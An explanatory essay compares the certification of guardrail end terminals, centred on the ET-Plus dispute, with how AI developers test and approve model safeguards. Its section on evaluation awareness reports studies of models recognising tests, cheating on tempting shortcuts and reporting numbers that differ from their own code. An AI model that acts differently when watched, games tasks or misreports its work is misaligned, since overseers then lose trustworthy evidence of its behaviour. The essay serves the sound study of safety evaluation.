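# Safeguards that pass certification and fail in use, from roadside hardware to AI

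## Roadside hardware, AI safeguards and how each is approved

A safety device can pass every test its standard requires and still injure people in use, because the tests cover only a few of the conditions it will meet. Somebody therefore has to monitor the device after approval and be able to tell whether an injury was due to a failure of the device or to bad luck.

Highway engineers have had this problem since the 1960s, when they began to crash-test guardrails and other roadside hardware. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar one. They test the safeguards on their models, then release the models to millions of people, some of whom try to get past the safeguards.

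### The end of a guardrail

A guardrail is a steel beam on posts that keeps a car away from a greater hazard, such as a tree or a steep drop. Crashes in which a vehicle left the road killed 17,791 people in the United States in 2014, more than half of all traffic deaths, according to *Highway Safety* (2016), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. The end of the beam points at oncoming traffic, and if a car strikes a bare end head-on, the rail can pierce the car. Engineers call this spearing.

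*Safety Analysis of Extruding W-Beam Guardrail Terminal Crashes*, a 2015 study by the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) and state highway officials, describes a series of attempts to stop guardrail ends from spearing cars, each of which created a new hazard. Before the 1950s, many rails ended in a cap of bent sheet metal, and these blunt ends frequently speared the cars that hit them. Engineers then turned the end down and anchored it in the ground. This nearly stopped the spearing, but more cars rolled over. The Breakaway Cable Terminal of the early 1970s worked well in crash tests with large cars, but later tests with subcompacts showed spearing again.

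The Texas A&M Transportation Institute developed the energy-absorbing end terminal in the 1980s. It has a steel head that fits over the end of the guardrail. The institute's *ET Plus® Development History* (2014), a developer's account of its own product and of the later ET-Plus model, names the parts: an impact plate that meets the car, guide channels that keep the head in line with the rail, and a throat that the rail passes through. A car that hits the plate squarely pushes the head down the rail. The throat flattens and bends the rail and feeds it out to the side, away from the car. Flattening the steel absorbs energy from the car and slows it down.

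The terminal has to absorb the vehicle's kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 4,400-pound pickup at 62 miles per hour, one of the standard test set-ups, carries about 770 kilojoules. At 44 miles per hour it carries half as much. The terminal has to be firm enough to stop the pickup and soft enough that a small car does not stop too violently for the people in it.

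Most end-on hits come at an angle. The car knocks the terminal's head out of line, the rail bends and forms a hinge, and the head swings away and lets the car through. This is called gating. It takes much less energy out of the car than a straight hit would, so the car carries on behind the guardrail, and the outcome depends heavily on what is there.

The rail can still enter the car. If it stops feeding through the terminal's throat while the car is moving, it may buckle, and the fold may come through a door or the floor. A terminal that worked as designed is also wrecked afterwards, with a curl of flattened steel beside it, so it takes some expertise to tell from a photograph whether a terminal worked.

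### From the developer to the contractor

Five parties handle a terminal before any driver can hit it, and none of them certifies that it will be safe on the road.

Manufacturers design most of the disputed roadside hardware, but universities and state transportation departments design some. The developer first takes the design to an accredited crash-test laboratory, of which GAO counted nine in the United States. The laboratory installs the device, runs vehicles into it and decides whether it passed. A national standard sets the test matrix, the fixed set of vehicles, speeds, angles and impact points. One laboratory put the price of a full-scale crash test at about $55,000, so a developer with a modified device has a reason to run only the tests that look critical. Eight of the nine laboratories told GAO that at least a few of their pass-or-fail decisions need engineering judgment, and six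 can test devices that colleagues in the same parent organization designed.

The developer may then send the test report, photographs and video to FHWA and ask for an eligibility letter. FHWA staff review the material and question the developer or the laboratory, but they rely heavily on the laboratory's own verdict.

A state can install a device and get its federal money back without a "federal-aid reimbursement eligibility letter" from FHWA. Under FHWA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the state can certify for itself that the hardware meets the crash-test criteria. FHWA's *Federal-aid Reimbursement Eligibility Process*, the agency's current guidance, describes the letters as a service to the states. Their role has been widely misunderstood, because the name sounds like a condition for federal money and FHWA itself wrote in a 2012 memo that the purpose of the letters was to establish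 eligibility for reimbursement.

GAO also found that crash testing was not a legal condition of federal funding, because FHWA had never written its policy into a regulation. Many of the state and federal officials GAO interviewed believed it was. Four states had no written crash-test requirement of their own because they thought a federal one applied, so in effect they had none. A National Academies committee shared this belief, writing in *Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments* that the federal government reimburses states only for devices that have proved crashworthy. That is FHWA's policy, but as of GAO's audit the agency had no power to withhold money from a state that ignored it.

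A letter also does not mean that FHWA has found the device safe. In 2015 the agency added a statement to its letters that eligibility "is not an approval, certification or endorsement." States still rely on the letters. Of the 44 that answered GAO's survey, 38 kept a list of approved products from which contractors choose, and in 32 of those 38, every piece of roadside hardware on the list had a letter. Minnesota's transportation department (MnDOT) prints the FHWA letter number beside each energy-absorbing terminal on its list.

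In the last step, the contractor picks a product from the list and installs it. Minnesota makes the installer responsible for following the manufacturer's instructions. Federal staff seldom check this step. Officials in four of the five FHWA division offices that GAO interviewed did not verify that states were installing products from their own lists.

A device can also change after approval. Under FHWA's *Open Letter* (2017), a new device must now complete the full set of recommended tests to earn a letter from the agency, but FHWA no longer issues letters for modifications to a tested device. It leaves those decisions to state and local agencies. In 2016, 12 states told GAO that they did not require developers to notify them when an approved device changed.

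NCHRP Report 350, published in 1993, governed crash tests of roadside hardware until 2009, when the association of state highway officials adopted the Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware (MASH), which was revised in 2016. *Roadside Safety Hardware Crash Criteria*, guidance from the Texas Department of Transportation, describes the main difference as a bigger, taller test pickup, to match what people now drive. MASH also changed the number of tests and the impact conditions, and made the pass criteria more objective. In 2010, researchers used the MASH criteria to test hardware that complied with Report 350, and 6 of the 21 tests ended in failure.

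Even so, states could keep installing the older designs. FHWA and the states did not agree on end dates until 2016, when they decided that new guardrail terminals should meet MASH after June 30, 2018. In March 2016, only two terminals had letters under MASH, against 13 under Report 350. Hardware often stays in place for 20 years or more, so drivers will encounter both generations for a long time. Minnesota still allows Report 350 terminals for maintenance. California's transportation department was issuing new instructions on the changeover for temporary traffic devices as late as May 2026, according to its page *Manual for Assessing Safety Hardware Implementation*.

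### What AI developers put around a model

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an AI system from causing harm or helping someone else cause it. The four kinds that matter most here act in different places.

Refusal training acts on the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples until it reliably declines certain requests, such as a request for a nerve agent recipe.

A filter is a safeguard outside the main model, usually a second model called a classifier. It checks what the user types or what the main model writes and blocks the exchange if it detects forbidden content. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons and exempts some trusted users from them.

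Limits on agents restrict what a model does instead of what it says. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or operating a browser. A limit fixes what the agent can reach, whatever it attempts. The usual example is a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, names sandboxes as the main protection while a model is still in research.

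Account enforcement targets the user. Staff or automated monitors review activity for signs of misuse, and the developer suspends the account. If someone requests a piece of malicious software in forty innocent-looking parts, each request may pass the filter, but the developer can still suspend the account once an analyst sees the requests together.

Developers stack these measures because one may catch what another misses, so a single miss is less dangerous than a rail going through a car door. In other respects the AI developer has the harder job. People probe AI safeguards for weaknesses and share what works, whereas drivers don't hit guardrails to find the angle at which they fail. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to hold but offers no guarantee, citing "continually adaptive attackers." A developer can also alter a filter for every user at once, while a guardrail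 terminal stays as the contractor left it until a car or the weather changes it.

### From internal tests to release

The route to approval for an AI safeguard is shorter than the roadside one, and most of it lies inside a single company.

Approval of an AI model starts with internal tests of what the model could do in the wrong hands and whether its safeguards hold. The more dangerous the model could be, the stronger the safeguards must be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That rating called for stronger safeguards before release. OpenAI had written the scale, made the assessment and chosen the safeguards. Developers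 test safeguards by having their own staff attack them, a practice known as red-teaming, and by paying outsiders who find a way through.

Outside testers, where there are any, come next. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. These organizations are AI's closest equivalent to crash-test laboratories, but unlike the laboratories, they do not work from a common test matrix. Anthropic calls its own outside review an experiment because there are no well-established organizations or procedures for it. Its policy requires a full review in two situations: when a risk report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term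 Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of Anthropic's board, asks for one. Public testing bodies also have a role, but in October 2026 OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was still urging governments to strengthen them.

The developer then publishes a system card, which sets out a new model's test results and safeguards. Anthropic has also begun publishing a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that a risk report must go further than a system card by giving the company's assessment of overall risk and its reasons for going ahead. Like the crash-test report, a system card is a disclosure, and publishing it does not constitute approval.

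The developer decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment can proceed, then inform the board and the trust. They need approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but have no veto. OpenAI's own procedure requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and again before release.

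In late 2026, AI developers usually approve their own safeguards. A highway department, by contrast, buys its terminals from other companies and can remove one from its approved list. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and recommends in it that third parties eventually determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic commits either to keep its protections in line with its latest risk report or to track noteworthy departures and report them, generally in a later report. Reports come three to six months apart, so an outsider could learn of a weakened filter well after the users who had been testing it.

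## What a passed test shows and what it leaves open

Anyone who concludes that a device is safe in use because it passed its tests assumes, usually without saying so, that the tests cover the conditions the device will meet, that the device in use is the same as the one tested, that whoever declared the pass judged it soundly, and that conditions have stayed much the same since the test. If any of these four assumptions is false, the conclusion does not follow. An AI developer who releases a safeguard on the strength of its tests needs all four to be true as well.

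### Four crashes

In the winter of 2014–15, Southwest Research Institute, a laboratory in San Antonio, ran four Report 350 crash tests on the ET-Plus guardrail terminal, all with the rail 27¾ inches high and a target speed of 100 km/h (62 mph). FHWA hired an engineer from Virginia Tech to check the work. Gabler (2015), in *Inspection and Assessment of Crash Test Protocols*, found that all four tests stayed within the standard's tolerances and that the terminal passed each one.

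| Test | Vehicle | Angle | Part of the vehicle's front that hits | Occupant impact speed (limit 12 m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-30 | Small car | 0° | A quarter of the car's width off center | 7.5 m/s |
| 3-31 | Pickup | 0° | Center | 7.1 m/s |
| 3-32 | Small car | 15° | Center | 8.5 m/s |
| 3-33 | Pickup | 15° | Center | 4.5 m/s |

The last column is the calculated speed at which a loose occupant would hit the inside of the vehicle. For the terminal to pass, the vehicle must also stay upright, the deceleration after that impact must not exceed 20 g, and the terminal must not push into the passenger compartment in a way that could seriously injure someone.

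A terminal can pass a crash test even when the vehicle ends up in danger. In test 3-30, the small car spun out on the traffic side of the rail, possibly into the next lane. That did not count against the terminal, because staying out of the next lane is only a preference in Report 350. In test 3-33, the pickup went through the terminal as intended and then hit a tree. Ferren (2015), in *NCHRP Report 350 Test Report Compilation*, attributed the truck's bent frame to the tree, which would have been part of the same crash for people in a pickup on a real road.

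MASH, the newer standard, lists conditions that crash tests omit, and the National Academies committee reproduced the list. It includes cars that hit side-on or while skidding, so that the wheels no longer follow the car's path. It also includes slopes and ditches, which change how a car moves before, during and after the impact, and differences in installation, such as how firmly the soil holds the posts or whether the barrier flares away from the road. At the San Antonio track, the crew set the posts in holes two feet across and packed standard soil around them in six-inch layers, which a contractor on a wet embankment may not be able to do.

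Suppose a terminal fails in a share *p* of all the crashes it will ever meet, and the four test crashes are a random sample of them. The chance that it passes all four is then (1 − *p*)⁴, which is about 5% when *p* is 53%. Four passes alone therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that the terminal fails in half of its crashes.

The same reasoning works for any number of tests. With no failures in *n* random trials, the upper bound is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and it is very close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than a few dozen. A laboratory would need about 3,000 crashes without a failure to show that a terminal fails in fewer than one crash in 1,000. Those tests would cost $165 million at the $55,000 per test that one laboratory quoted to GAO.

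Engineers choose crash tests to represent the "worst practical conditions" of speed and angle. They then argue from mechanics that a terminal that can handle both a heavy pickup and a light car at 62 mph should handle gentler hits too. Nobody approves terminals by treating the tests as a random sample, and the 53% is not an estimate of how often the ET-Plus fails. The argument from mechanics can be much stronger than one based on a sample of four, but it only works if the engineers have correctly identified the worst conditions and if a terminal that survives them also survives milder ones.

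A terminal that passes a crash test at high speed can usually be assumed to work at lower speeds, but the same reasoning doesn't hold for vehicle size or angle of impact. The Breakaway Cable Terminal did well with large cars but speared subcompacts, so the large cars had been the easier test. A car that slides into a terminal sideways takes the impact on a door instead of the engine block, and it may fare worse at 40 mph than a car that hits head-on at 60. In 2015 a joint federal and state task force concluded that Report 350 did not fully address side impacts or shallow-angle ones.

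Laboratories use the same kind of argument to skip tests. GAO found one case where engineers decided, based on an earlier test with a larger vehicle, that a device did not need the MASH small-car test. They recorded the decision but did not explain their reasons in detail, which made it hard for a reviewer to tell whether they were right.

### Prompts, attackers and outside testers

Tests of AI safeguards are far cheaper than crash tests, so the samples are bigger. A filter benchmark is a fixed list of harmful and benign prompts, and the score depends on how many of each the filter blocks. The same lists are used to test refusal training. One list, WildGuardTest, has 749 harmful prompts and 940 benign ones, according to *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging language models. A safeguard that stopped all 749 would have an upper bound of about 0.4% on its failure rate, which still allows about 4,000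 answers per million harmful requests.

Even this bound holds only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will send. They are not, because someone collected them at one point in time from what people were trying then. Crash engineers can use mechanics to identify the hardest impacts, but no theory identifies the hardest prompt of a given kind, so a safeguard that blocks an elaborate attack may miss a crude one in another language. Attackers also repeat whatever works, so a weakness that affects one prompt in 10,000 on a benchmark can account for most harmful requests a week after someone posts it online.

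Red-teaming is a search for holes in a safeguard. One successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a month without one may mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the attackers were tired or unimaginative. Anthropic makes a similar point on its Alignment Science Blog about scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. If one model fails more often than another, the researchers may not have found the version of the scenario that would make the second model misbehave.

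Outside testers bring fresh ideas and have no stake in the release date, but they too can test only a limited set of scenarios with the time and access they are given. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated.

### Models that recognize a test

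Unlike a guardrail, which behaves the same on a test track as on a highway, an AI model may behave differently in a test than in real use because it can sometimes tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. If a model does behave differently, its test results are not reliable evidence of how it will behave in real use.

It is well established that models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A separate study, *Evaluation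 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), replicated the basic finding on 37 open models.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they do it unprompted. The real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

It is harder to establish whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 63.3% of the time when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated and 36.3% when it did not. Recognition may have made the models refuse more often, but the gap could arise even if it had no effect, because blatantly harmful prompts are both easier to recognize as tests and easier to refuse.

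Experimenters have tried to settle this by changing models' awareness that they are being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, identified the internal activity that accompanies test awareness in several open models and increased or reduced it. Reducing it raised the rate at which Qwen3 carried out harmful tasks from 20% to 42%, but lowered QwQ's rate from 36% to 29%. Some models apparently behave better because they think they may be watched, while others comply with harmful requests because they take them for an exercise.

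Later work casts some doubt on experiments of this kind. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) located 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote that it was being tested, and held them at their ordinary level. Remarks about testing fell from 13–52% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. In QwQ, refusals fell too, including in runs where the model had never mentioned a test. The remarks explained only 4–10% of this decline, and about half of it came from the same neurons' direct effect on refusal. If a researcher suppresses "test awareness" and sees more harmful answers, part of the increase may therefore come from damage to the model's ability to refuse.

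Evidence from the newest commercial models is thinner and mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests than in real work. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations moved its score in opposite directions. The models seem to have been guessing what the examiner wanted, some of them incorrectly.

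Simply telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a test reduced its cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in an environment with a tempting shortcut, but in only 7% when an added line said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

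Anthropic has reported that the problem is growing. In 43% of transcripts from its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company published almost nothing on how large the resulting changes in behavior were or whether they made the model look safer or more dangerous. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic had withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 a year earlier because the model so often recognized them as tests.

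When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its safety score can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the model and the test, so testers cannot lower every score by the same amount to correct for it. Li and colleagues recommend that developers publish a measure of test recognition with each safety result. Readers would then know which results to distrust, but not whether those scores are too high or too low.

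### The tested item and the one in use

According to the first page of the San Antonio test report, the results "apply only to the specific samples tested." The manufacturer is responsible for making sure that other units match. It took a national controversy before a joint task force measured more than 1,000 installed ET-Plus units and concluded that the tested ones were representative. By contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) routinely buys cars from dealers' lots and crash-tests them, so the manufacturer cannot pick the sample.

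From January 2027, under the European Union's new machinery rules, AI components that perform a safety function will go through something like the guardrail procedure. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the routes, in which an outside body examines a sample and the manufacturer then vouches that everything it produces afterwards is the same.

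Software has an advantage here, because every copy of a model is identical. But people use the model together with filters, instructions and account rules, and the developer can change any of these overnight. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model lists corrections dated June 11. Most are trivial, such as a mislabeled figure and some British spellings, but the last reports that Anthropic had changed how one group of safeguards behaved, those concerning the development of frontier language models, and had rewritten the descriptions to match. Anthropic disclosed the change promptly, but anyone who had read the card only on June 9 was relying on an outdated description of those safeguards by June 11.

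### Who decides that a test was passed

GAO was impressed by the crash-test laboratories' paperwork. Each sample report had at least 20 photographs and enough detail for an outside reader to follow how the laboratory had run the test and interpreted the results. But the auditors were worried about who decided whether a product had passed. Of the six laboratories that could test their own parent organization's products, two belonged to manufacturers, three to universities and one to a state transportation department. Only two of the six told GAO that they formally kept designers out of that decision, and only one of those two had this in writing.

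One laboratory estimated that up to 30% of tests need engineering judgment. Another described a test in which a post sliced holes in the car's floor. Its staff called this a failure, although they thought MASH did not specify whether such holes count as one.

FHWA let the laboratories decide whether a device had passed. GAO reviewed ten of the agency's files and could not tell from them why FHWA had issued the letters. NHTSA takes the raw data from its laboratories and decides for itself. GAO called the laboratories' position a potential threat to independence, which does not mean that anyone had passed a bad device.

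A second model usually judges the responses in tests of AI safeguards, because nobody can read every answer, and the results depend heavily on the instructions that model gets. Feng and colleagues describe the rules of two common benchmarks. SorryBench counts a model as having complied if it gives part of the harmful help, even if it adds a disclaimer. AgentHarm, which tests agents on tasks with several steps, counts a run as a refusal if any one of the model's messages is a refusal. An agent that refuses the third step but completes the others could therefore count as having refused.

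A capable model can also mislead whoever checks its work. When automatic graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts and suspected a bug in the graders because the model's account seemed so honest. Closer inspection showed that the graders were right and that the model had reported numbers that differed from the ones in its code.

### Conditions that change after the test

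The San Antonio tests followed Report 350, a 1993 standard, and used Geo Metros from 1997 and 1999 as the small cars, along with pickups from 1994 and 1995. American vehicles have grown taller and heavier since then, and some unchanged steel hardware that had passed under Report 350 failed when it was retested under MASH in 2010.

That drift took nearly two decades. The equivalent can take days for an AI safeguard, because attackers need only one new trick. Locherer and colleagues propose that developers attach indicators to the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Each indicator would track one claim in that argument after release. For the claim that a camera system reliably detects people, an indicator might count the successive frames in which the system misses someone. Five misses in a row would mean that the claim no longer holds and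 that engineers must look for the cause, ideally before anyone gets hurt.

### The case for a fixed test

The best argument for keeping standard tests despite these limits is that failing one is much more informative than passing one. *SLIM* reports that its merged model built on Google's Gemma refused 59% of the 749 harmful prompts in WildGuardTest, and the one built on Meta's Llama refused 76%. These results are enough to show, without a random sample of real users, that neither model should be the only barrier between the public and dangerous instructions. Similarly, a guardrail terminal that spears a Geo Metro on a flat, dry track can be rejected without testing it on a hillside in the rain.

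A fixed test also lets people compare products. *SLIM* could rank 11 methods of merging models, on benign prompts as well as harmful ones, because every candidate faced the same prompts. The benign prompts matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. If each developer had drawn its own random sample of user requests, a difference between two scores might reflect only a difference between the developers' customers.

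Repeating a test also exposes errors in the testing. In 2015 the crash-test laboratories compared how they measured the height of a test vehicle's hood, which affects the angle of the hit, and voted to standardize the method. They could make this comparison only because they were all supposed to be running the same test.

A laboratory can find the worst designs by crashing an old, unoccupied pickup, while evidence from real crashes or misuse arrives only after people have been exposed to the hazard.

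## The ET-Plus guardrail terminal and its disputed field record

In 2015 the ET-Plus and its predecessor, the ET-2000, were the most common energy-absorbing terminals on American highways. The manufacturer had altered the ET-Plus ten years earlier without telling FHWA, and plaintiffs were blaming the altered version for at least eight deaths. By 2017 a jury, an appeals court, a crash laboratory and two task forces had examined the terminal, but it was still unclear whether the altered version was more dangerous than the one it replaced.

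### A change of one inch

The Texas A&M Transportation Institute designed the ET-Plus, and Trinity Highway Products, part of Trinity Industries, makes it under an exclusive license. FHWA accepted the terminal in January 2000 after one new crash test, with a pickup, and otherwise relied on earlier tests of the ET-2000, which had the same throat.

The guide channels on that version were five inches wide. Engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute thought this gave the rail more room than it needed and recommended four-inch channels to keep the head better aligned. In May 2005 they used a four-inch head in one small-car test, part of a series on a taller, 31-inch guardrail, and the terminal passed. Trinity sent the test report to FHWA, which accepted the 31-inch system that September.

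The report covered the changes for the taller rail but did not mention the narrower channels. Trinity and the institute later said that a drawing of the new head had been left out of the report by mistake. *Joshua Harman v. Trinity Industries, Inc., et al* (Higginbotham, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, quotes a 2004 email that the jury also heard about. In it, a Trinity executive put the saving at $2 a head, or $50,000 a year, and wrote, "I'm feeling that we could make this change with no announcement." But the executive also predicted a better product, the saving was less than a tenth of one percent of Trinity's gross profit, and Trinity consulted the institute's engineers before going ahead.

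### Harman's lawsuit

FHWA learned of the change from Joshua Harman, a rival of Trinity's who had installed its terminals and later made his own, until his companies failed. Harman toured the country looking for wrecked terminals, collected six to eight ET-Plus heads, and identified five changes: the guide channels were shorter as well as narrower, the exit gap for the flattened rail was smaller, the throat was lower, and the side plates were steeper. He argued that the rail could now jam in the throat and spear the car.

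Harman stood to profit from a recall of the ET-Plus, which a prospectus for investors in one of his companies described as a billion-dollar opportunity. But he was right that the terminal had changed. He showed FHWA his evidence in January 2012, and officials measured and photographed the heads. Trinity admitted the omission a month later. FHWA watched the video of the May 2005 test, concluded that the head in it had the narrow channels, and kept the terminal eligible for federal money.

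In March 2012 Harman sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the proceeds. The Justice Department declined to join the case. On June 17, 2014, a month before the trial, FHWA wrote in a memo that the ET-Plus had "an unbroken chain of eligibility" going back to 2005.

The judge stopped the first trial after four days because of both sides' conduct. At the second, in October 2014, the jury found that Trinity had knowingly made or used a false record or statement material to a false claim, according to Troutman's *A Case to Watch*.

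The jury put the government's loss at $175 million, roughly the $218 million Washington had reimbursed states for ET-Plus units between 2006 and 2013, minus $43 million for the units' scrap value. The judge tripled the loss to $525 million, as the law requires, and added a penalty of $8,250 for each of 16,771 false claims, bringing the final judgment of June 9, 2015, to $663,360,750. (The appeal court's opinion gives the tripled damages as $575 million, which is inconsistent with the total it reports.) Courthouse News reported that Harman would get $218 million, or 30% of the award, but 30% is $199 million, and the other $19 million is legal fees.

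Trinity appealed. "We believe the evidence clearly shows that no fraud was committed," its spokesman said in Claims Journal's *Guardrail Fraud Award Grows to $663M to Trinity's Dismay* (2015).

### The reversal

On September 29, 2017, the regional federal appeals court threw out the judgment. To win, Harman had to prove that Trinity's false statement was material, meaning it had a natural tendency to influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2016 that the government's paying a claim in full while knowing about a violation is very strong evidence that the violation was not material.

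Higginbotham reasoned that FHWA had known about the changes by June 2014 and kept paying. FHWA knew largely because Harman had told it, so his disclosure helped defeat his own case.

Harman replied that Trinity had obtained the memo by fraud, by concealing some of the changes and five failed crash tests. The court found that FHWA had learned of the changes from Harman's own presentation. The failed tests were of an experimental guardrail, angled away from the road, that Trinity never sold. Harman also pointed out that many states had stopped buying the terminal, which the court attributed to the publicity around the verdict.

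The court saw a strong argument that Trinity had broken no clear rule, because Report 350 leaves engineers to judge whether a design change needs a new test, but it did not rule on the question. The president of Trinity Highway Products had testified that the company should have presented the change to FHWA and "mistakenly" had not.

None of this settled whether the terminal was safe. Higginbotham called the charge that it was "killing and maiming" people debatable, and held that a jury could not overrule FHWA without a reason to doubt that the agency's decision was genuine. That ruling puts a lot of trust in FHWA, even though GAO's auditors could not tell from the agency's files why it had issued its eligibility letters.

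### The retests and the eighth crash

The day after the verdict, FHWA asked Trinity to have the terminal retested at an independent laboratory. Trinity suspended sales in the meantime. According to FHWA's *Retesting of the ET-Plus*, the test units came from the California highway department's stock, to make sure they matched those on the road. Four tests used a rail height of 27¾ inches, which Virginia had demanded, and four used 31 inches, the height in the 2005 tests.

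The first series of crash tests ran from December 10, 2014, to January 6, 2015, according to FHWA's *Full Scale Crash Testing of the ET-Plus Guardrail Terminal* (2015). The second ran from January 15 to 27, according to Ferren's *Full-Scale Crash Evaluations of the ET Plus® End Terminal* (2015). The appeal court's opinion gives only the first set of dates. The laboratory, FHWA and Clay Gabler, the agency's outside expert, each concluded that the terminal had passed all eight tests. In one test the pickup was going 3 km/h slower than the standard allows, but all three thought the extra speed would have made no difference.

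The last test was much more contentious. A 1998 Geo Metro hit the terminal off center by a quarter of the car's width. The rail folded, the car spun, and the fold struck the driver's door at about 41 km/h, pushing it in as far as the steering wheel. The laboratory later measured the dent in the passenger compartment at 6.75 inches. Report 350 rules out any deformation that "could cause serious injuries," but sets no numerical limit. The dummy in the driver's seat had no sensors.

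Gabler therefore looked for a similar crash in which the dummy had sensors. In a government test from 2000, a moving barrier had hit the side of a Geo Metro at 50 km/h. The sideways force on the dummy's thigh bone peaked at 1.7 kilonewtons, well under the 2.8-kilonewton limit for a good rating from a leading insurance institute. Gabler concluded that a serious injury was unlikely, but noted that the barrier had spread its force along the whole side of the car, while the folded rail had concentrated its force on a narrow part of the door.

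In *Guardrails Media Call* (Nadeau and Furst, 2015), FHWA put the chance of serious injury at 0.3%, based on 17 years of records of crashes with similar damage to the door.

Sean Kane, president of the nonprofit The Safety Institute, wrote to FHWA that the test "is clearly a fail" (Claims Journal, 2015). He called it "the real-world failure scenario" that had caused the controversy. Trinity's spokesman replied that Kane was "just wrong" and that the ET-Plus had passed.

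Safety Research & Strategies (2015), on a blog openly hostile to the terminal, raised three technical objections. A car door springs back after a crash, so the 6.75-inch measurement understates how far it was pushed in. The crash records behind the 0.3% figure included rollovers and collisions with other cars, both of which involve less concentrated force. FHWA considered only lower-leg injuries, although the door hit the dummy's upper leg.

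The last objection is important because, on the injury scale FHWA used, a broken thigh bone counts as serious but a broken shin does not. If the analysts looked only below the knee, they would have found very few serious injuries however hard the door hit.

Harman's lawyers also cited an older guideline that limited such damage to six inches. FHWA replied in Roads & Bridges' *FHWA defends guardrail test* (2015) that it no longer used the guideline and that the study behind the criticism was not about doors. MASH allows 9 to 12 inches at the front door. Gabler did not rely on that limit either, because it came from frontal crashes.

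No available limit applied to this crash, and nobody had measured its effect on the driver. Gabler's comparison is the best evidence available and supports a pass, but the margin is unknown, and the 0.3% figure is far too precise.

### More than 1,000 terminals on the road

Some critics suspected that Trinity had made more than one version of the four-inch head, in which case the laboratory might have tested the wrong one. FHWA and the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) set up a joint task force to check. Federal engineers measured 1,048 installed units in five states with a tape measure and a carpenter's rule for its report, *Task Force on ET-Plus 4" Dimensions* (2015).

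The gap where the rail leaves the head should be at least one inch, and it was in all 1,038 units where it could be measured. The height of the guide chute where it enters the head was within tolerance in 98.7% of units. The task force found no sign of a second version and judged the eight tested units to be typical.

Dean Sicking, an engineer, objected that the tests had not used the worst case. The task force replied that Report 350 calls for a representative unit. The task force could not say whether units outside the tolerances would perform differently. Because it measured only four-inch heads, its results cannot show whether the five-inch heads had been safer.

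### The crash study

A second task force examined real crashes. FHWA and AASHTO published its findings on September 11, 2015, but two years later the appeal court still described the task force's work as unfinished.

FHWA gathered 1,231 cases. Massachusetts supplied 560, Harman 231 and Washington State 162, and the rest came from federal databases, other states, The Safety Institute and the press. Agency staff picked 161 for detailed review. They chose cases with enough information to judge the terminal, and increasingly looked for deaths, serious injuries, rollovers and rails that had entered the car. They set aside many crashes in which the terminal seemed to have worked. This was a sensible way to study how terminals fail, but the 161 cases cannot be used to estimate the failure rate.

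Nine state officials and three outside experts, including Gabler, reviewed the cases separately, then met for two days in May 2015. None of the case files was complete. Many had no usable photographs of the car or the terminal after the crash, and hardly any had photographs of the terminal before it.

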